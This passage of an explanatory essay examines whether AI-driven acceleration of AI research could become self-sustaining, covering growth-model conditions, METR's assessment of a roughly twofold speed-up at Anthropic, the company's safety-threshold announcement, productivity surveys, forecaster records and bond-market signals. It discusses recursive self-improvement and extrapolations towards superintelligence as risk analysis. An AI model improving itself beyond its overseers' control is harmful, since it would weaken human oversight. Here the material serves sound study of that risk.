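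If the stock of chips stays fixed, a 1 per cent improvement in software raises software's yearly gain by 0.6 per cent. Because that is less than 1 per cent, each doubling takes longer than the last. The same is true of chips if software stays fixed. But if both grow by 1 per cent, the yearly gain in each rises by 1.1 per cent, and growth accelerates. The grid's largest eigenvalue is 1.1, and Davidson and colleagues show that growth accelerates by itself when this number is above 1.

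Neither loop could sustain an explosion alone, but the two together might, so a forecaster who examined each separately could wrongly rule one out. Evidence that a shortage of computing power would stop a software explosion is therefore weaker evidence against an economic explosion, in which the supply of computing power can grow.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that "output" in these equations can also mean one AI company's revenue, so the economic loop doesn't have to involve the whole economy. Better models bring in more money, which buys more chips, and this is already happening without any large effect on GDP. AI companies also get most of their money from investors, so the loop can run for some time on expected profits.

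The condition shows whether growth will accelerate but not how soon, because the grid contains no delays. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the technological ones, and an economy could pass the threshold long before anyone noticed faster growth.

### Signs in the national accounts

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), Nordhaus looked for early signs of one. The main question in his model is whether computers and information can substitute for other inputs. If they can, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital should be earning a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a rising share of capital. Nordhaus concluded from these and similar tests that a singularity was not near.

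More recent figures are mixed. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of American business income was 35 per cent in 1950 and 33 per cent in 2000, but rose to 42 per cent in 2023. By contrast, Jones shows that information technology has stayed below 5 per cent of economic output since 1985, because its price fell about as quickly as its use spread. American output per hour rose by about 3 per cent a year during the computer boom around 2000, according to the Taipei Times (2026), but at an annual rate of only 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025.

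Capital's share of income may not be a reliable sign of an explosion. It rises towards 100 per cent if machines are close substitutes for people. In Jones and Tonetti's central case, it stays at around 37 per cent while growth accelerates, because machines take over more tasks but each of those tasks becomes cheaper. A steady share is therefore consistent with both normal growth and the early stages of an explosion. If some tasks always need people, capital's share eventually falls to zero, because human work is the only scarce thing left to pay for.

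GDP also misses part of what AI provides. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The total was well above what AI companies earn from the chatbots. This could explain some, but probably not most, of the gap between what AI can do and what it has added to GDP. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

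### Better at AI research, but not at everything

Most models of an intelligence explosion treat AI capability as a single quantity, but Cunningham and colleagues divide it into "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and "broad" capabilities, which help to produce everything else. A software explosion needs only the narrow kind, because an AI that gets better at making AI software more efficient can speed up its own improvement even if it gets no better at running a hospital or negotiating a contract.

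Suppose that every doubling of software efficiency makes AI 10 per cent better at AI research. The first doubling also makes it 10 per cent better at other work, but the second adds only 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if efficiency doubled a hundred times, faster and faster, the AI would never become more than about 21 per cent better at other work. Broad capabilities can accelerate too only if their gain from each doubling does not shrink too quickly.

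Such a split is plausible because AI learns most easily from problems whose answers a program can check. A program can test whether a new algorithm runs faster, but not whether a business strategy was wise. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect faster progress in mathematics, games and software development as well as AI research, and perhaps in computational chemistry, while messier fields progress slowly.

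The split might not last. An AI working only on efficiency could discover, for instance, how to learn a new job from a few examples, which would help in almost every occupation. Narrow progress would then become broad progress quite suddenly.

Economic statistics are a poor early warning of an explosion, because one can infer very little about how fast AI is improving from GDP growth of 2 per cent. One would expect slow growth during a narrow acceleration, but also if a company kept its best systems for its own research, or if broadly capable AI arrived while people still did the physical work. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, even perfect and unlimited software would add only 1 or 2 per cent to output, less than the economy normally gains in a year or so.

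An explosion in capability also doesn't determine how fast the economy will grow. With unlimited cognitive labour, output might rise by a fifth and then return to its old growth rate, or more than triple, depending on how well cognitive labour can substitute for scarce physical work. Output would keep doubling every year or two only if machines could also do the physical work and build more machines quickly. Forecasts of software progress don't include any of these quantities.

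AI could still have large effects early on, even if the economy grows slowly. Jones observes that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may speed up its harms, because one broken link can break the chain. AI that was superhuman only at software would add little to GDP, but someone could use it to hack the financial system.

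## What do the measurements and forecasts made so far show?

Three claims about AI progress are easy to confuse. The weakest is that progress is fast, with some measures of capability doubling in months, and the evidence for this is strong. A stronger claim is that progress is accelerating, so that doubling times are getting shorter. There is reasonable evidence of this at one company, though much of it is secret. The strongest claim is that the acceleration sustains itself, and would continue even if AI companies hired nobody and bought no more chips. The best published calculation suggests that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining in mid-2026, but changing one assumption would reverse that result.

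### Fast, and perhaps faster than before

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 3.6 months. The length of the longest tasks that the best public models could complete half the time rose from about an hour of skilled work in March 2025 to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months.

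Time horizons are growing roughly twice as fast as they did in 2019–2025. AI doing research can't explain all of this speedup, because some of it came when AI was still contributing little to research. METR had already noted a doubling time of about four months among the newest models in its first paper on time horizons, in March 2025. And a longer time horizon mostly means greater reliability on tasks with checkable answers.

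Revenue has also grown faster each year. The writer Benjamin Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

But total revenue can grow faster each year even if no company's growth rate rises. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If one company starts with 90 per cent of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while the other grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Todd points out that a real acceleration would require Anthropic to keep up its tenfold growth once it earns most of the revenue.

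### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and about fifteen interviews with its staff. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though AI companies give it access to their models.

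METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

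| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic has sped up less than its own scores suggest.

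The estimated speed-up also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. When internal models are included, that explanation no longer fits, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who rely on public models may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

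### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Progress could have doubled because Anthropic used much more computing power to train its models or hired more researchers. METR examined data on both. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If the contributions add up, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of twice.

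Outsiders can't check this attribution because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence that were missing. Mowshowitz writes that METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted this analysis too.

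The published evidence supports a faster pace at Anthropic fairly well, but the claim that AI caused most of it depends on trusting METR's judgement. There is some reason to trust it, because METR disagreed with Anthropic where it thought the company had understated the change. Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's warning threshold. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

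### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at progress twice as fast as both the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. The day before, the company had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The policy allows this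 because it applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling.

There is good reason to count expectations, because the research behind faster progress is months old by the time a benchmark shows it. Anthropic admitted in the same series of filings that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But the announcement is a forecast, and outsiders can't examine the basis for it. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much faster it expected progress to be, and its forecasts for future models are among the material it had METR leave out. As evidence that progress has already doubled, the announcement adds little to METR's report.

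### A doubled pace can fade

Acceleration caused by AI does not necessarily sustain itself. Suppose research effort triples every year, r (the returns to software research) is 1 and β is 0.5, and a new coding tool suddenly doubles the pace of software progress but never improves. The faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the pace falls to 1.4 times its old level after a year and 1.2 times after two. To keep the pace doubled, AI has to become more and more helpful. For progress to keep accelerating by itself, that help has to grow faster than the research gets harder.

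Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three numbers:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

- **The return to research is about 1.** This is r again. They take algorithmic efficiency to triple every year, and research effort to have tripled too, based on the growth of companies' staff and of the world's stock of AI chips.
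- **The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5.** They measure capability in points on Epoch's index. Models trained with twice as much computing power score about 4.5 points higher, and the calculation assumes that a doubling of efficiency does the same. That works out at one point for roughly every 15 per cent of extra efficiency.
- **The response of research to capability is unknown.** It is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI gains one point.

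Given the first and third numbers, the unknown one has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for progress to speed up by itself. When efficiency rises by 15 per cent, AI gains one point, which is how much higher Claude Opus 4.8 scores than Opus 4.7. With r at 1, researchers then need about 15 per cent more effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. Progress therefore speeds up if the extra point makes research more than 15 per cent more productive.

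To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code, and assume that AI was not yet making engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that using Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is about 9 per cent a point. Meeting the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

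### How far to trust the 9 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for not explaining what the survey asked or how long people spent answering. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic survey, considered it weak evidence because of its sample size and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In a larger METR (2026) survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4- to twofold.

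The fourfold gain also appears in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Even an accurate figure would cover only people's own work, which is one part of research effort. If staff and experiments count equally, making people four times as productive only doubles the effort.

The other two numbers are also uncertain. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 study of the main stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate, for all software improvements together, of tenfold a year. Research effort may also have grown faster recently, because companies now use so much more computing power to run coding models. The 6.5 assumes that better algorithms help as much as more computing power at every scale, although many improvements help mainly in large training runs. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

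| Assumption | Threshold per point | Actual response per point |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% | 9% |
| AI makes staff only twice as productive | 15% | 4% |
| Staff account for half of research effort | 15% | 4% |

In the second row, the acceleration would already be self-sustaining. That row combines a recent estimate of faster efficiency gains with an older estimate of research effort, so its threshold is probably too low. Even so, the result is not robust, and it is most useful as a list of what companies would have to measure.

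An average over 16 points may also hide an increase in the response, which Cunningham and colleagues expect because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They cite a test in which AI and human researchers chose the next step in a research project. Anthropic's 2025 models made the better choice half of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI completed 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August.

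The volume of code is harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) shows that under standard economic models this would make each researcher more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. AI may well write longer code, and writing code is only part of a researcher's job.

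### From a doubled pace to superintelligence?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic. Cotra argues that if progress has doubled, AI must be helping researchers by far more than a factor of two:

1. Capability depends on both software and training compute. If the growth of training compute has not changed, software must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps two- to threefold once the uncertainty about AI's share is included.
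2. Software progress depends on both researchers and experiments. If the two count equally, making software progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. The gain has to keep growing just to hold the faster pace. By now it may need to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from its internal models. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. If the acceleration compounds, naively extrapolating it gives superintelligence within a year.

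Cotra's figures are consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' result. If labour and experiments count equally, ten times as much labour raises research effort about 3.2-fold. Spread over 16 points, that is a rise of 7 per cent per point, still less than half the threshold. The internal models probably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would make the rise per point even smaller. So AI can double the pace of progress at a company without the acceleration sustaining itself.

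The latest gains are more worrying than the average. If both surveys were right, productivity tripled between them, from a fourfold gain to a twelvefold one. If research effort also tripled, as the original calculation would assume, the response was above the threshold if the newer models scored less than about seven points more than the older one. If labour is only half of research effort, the gap would have to be less than about four points. Both surveys rely on self-reports and may have asked different questions, so the comparison is too weak to show that AI has crossed the threshold, though it does show how quickly the answer could change.

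Cunningham and colleagues also say the response might fall again, because AI agents that improve algorithms on their own often make quick gains at first and then run into diminishing returns. Companies could tell which effect was stronger by tracking how much research each new model adds, with staff and computing power held fixed.

### Who forecast this best?

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study of what AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) expected to happen if AI research were automated. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent.

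The question is still open, but the evidence since then has favoured the higher number. Scores on Epoch's index rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, so a doubling of the index's pace implies roughly a doubling of the growth rate of effective compute. If METR's assessment is right, one company reached a doubling about 14 months after the pilot. However, the forecast was for a tripling, and the estimate for all developers is only a factor of 1.4.

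People who follow AI research closely also underestimated AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario that many readers considered extreme.

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but predicted that models would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a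 test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026; they had reached 94 per cent by September.

Simple extrapolation of a recent trend would have done well for time horizons. Starting from one hour in March 2025, here is what each doubling time predicts for November 2026:

| Method | Time horizon after 20 months |
|---|---|
| Extend the seven-month doubling time of 2019–2025 | 7 hours |
| Extend the four-month doubling time of the newest models | 32 hours |
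| Longest horizon METR measured for a public model | 27 hours |

METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the match is less exact than it looks. The best method here assumed only that the recent trend was real and would continue, and it needed no theory of self-improvement. A cautious forecaster in early 2025 might have dismissed the four-month doubling time as noise, because it was based on only a few models.

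The forecasts Todd scored don't show that the most optimistic forecasters are generally the best. The forecasts were not independent tests, because faster-than-expected progress raises both benchmark scores and revenue. Progress surprised almost everyone during those 18 months, so anyone who leaned towards faster progress would have scored well, whatever their reasoning. Company leaders also knew about unreleased models, which may explain their success better than skill does.

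The scoring also did not test forecasts of an explosion, since a steady doubling time of four months would have produced much the same results. More demanding predictions are now on record. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

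### What growth figures and interest rates add

None of this was visible in official growth figures for 2025. The American economy grew by roughly 2 per cent, and output per hour was rising no faster by the end of the year. Those figures mostly cover the period before the acceleration METR found, and a narrow acceleration might not show up in them anyway.

The gap can't last if AI revenue keeps growing at its recent pace. Revenue of $100 billion a year equals about a third of 1 per cent of American output. If it grew eightfold each year, it would reach nearly 3 per cent after one year and about a fifth after two. Some of that money would come from abroad or from other companies' sales, but within two years either revenue growth would have to slow sharply or the national accounts would look very different.

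Interest rates might give an earlier signal, because they depend on what people expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish (2023) argued in *AGI and the EMH* that markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know.) People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. In both cases savers would demand a higher return, and long-term interest rates would rise. A standard formula for the first case is

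i ≈ d + θg

where i is the interest rate after inflation, d is how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If d is 1 per cent and θ is 1, then growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of about 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives about 31 per cent. Actual rates on long-term government bonds were nowhere near that. In 2025 the American government could borrow for 30 years at about 2.5 per cent above inflation.

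The argument is strong against the idea that investors are confident of an imminent boom, but it can't exclude a moderate chance of one. Suppose investors think there may be 20 more years of normal growth, followed by ten years at 30 per cent. With the same d and θ, the interest rate on a 30-year bond depends on how likely they think the boom is:

| Chance of a boom | 30-year interest rate after inflation |
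|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10 per cent | 3.3% |
| 50 per cent | 5.1% |
| 90 per cent | 9.1% |
| Certain | 11.7% |

A 10 per cent chance of a boom raises the rate by only about a third of a percentage point, because the bond is still valuable if the boom never comes. Rates move by more than that for ordinary reasons. Between late 2021 and late 2023, the American 30-year rate after inflation rose by about three percentage points, mainly because the central bank was fighting inflation.

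Critics also doubt that bond prices contain much information about AI. An investor who foresees a boom might have to hold a losing position for years before others agree, and one who foresees extinction has little reason to bet on it, because they would not live to spend the winnings. The formula assumes that savers share in the growth. If they instead expect AI to take their jobs while a few owners collect the gains, they have a reason to save more, which would push interest rates down.

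In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American bond yields fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In a simple model like Chow and colleagues', the fall means investors came to expect slower growth in consumption or thought extreme outcomes less likely. It could equally mean that they became more worried about their wages. Since the same AI news can move interest rates in either direction, low rates are weak evidence about when an intelligence explosion might happen.
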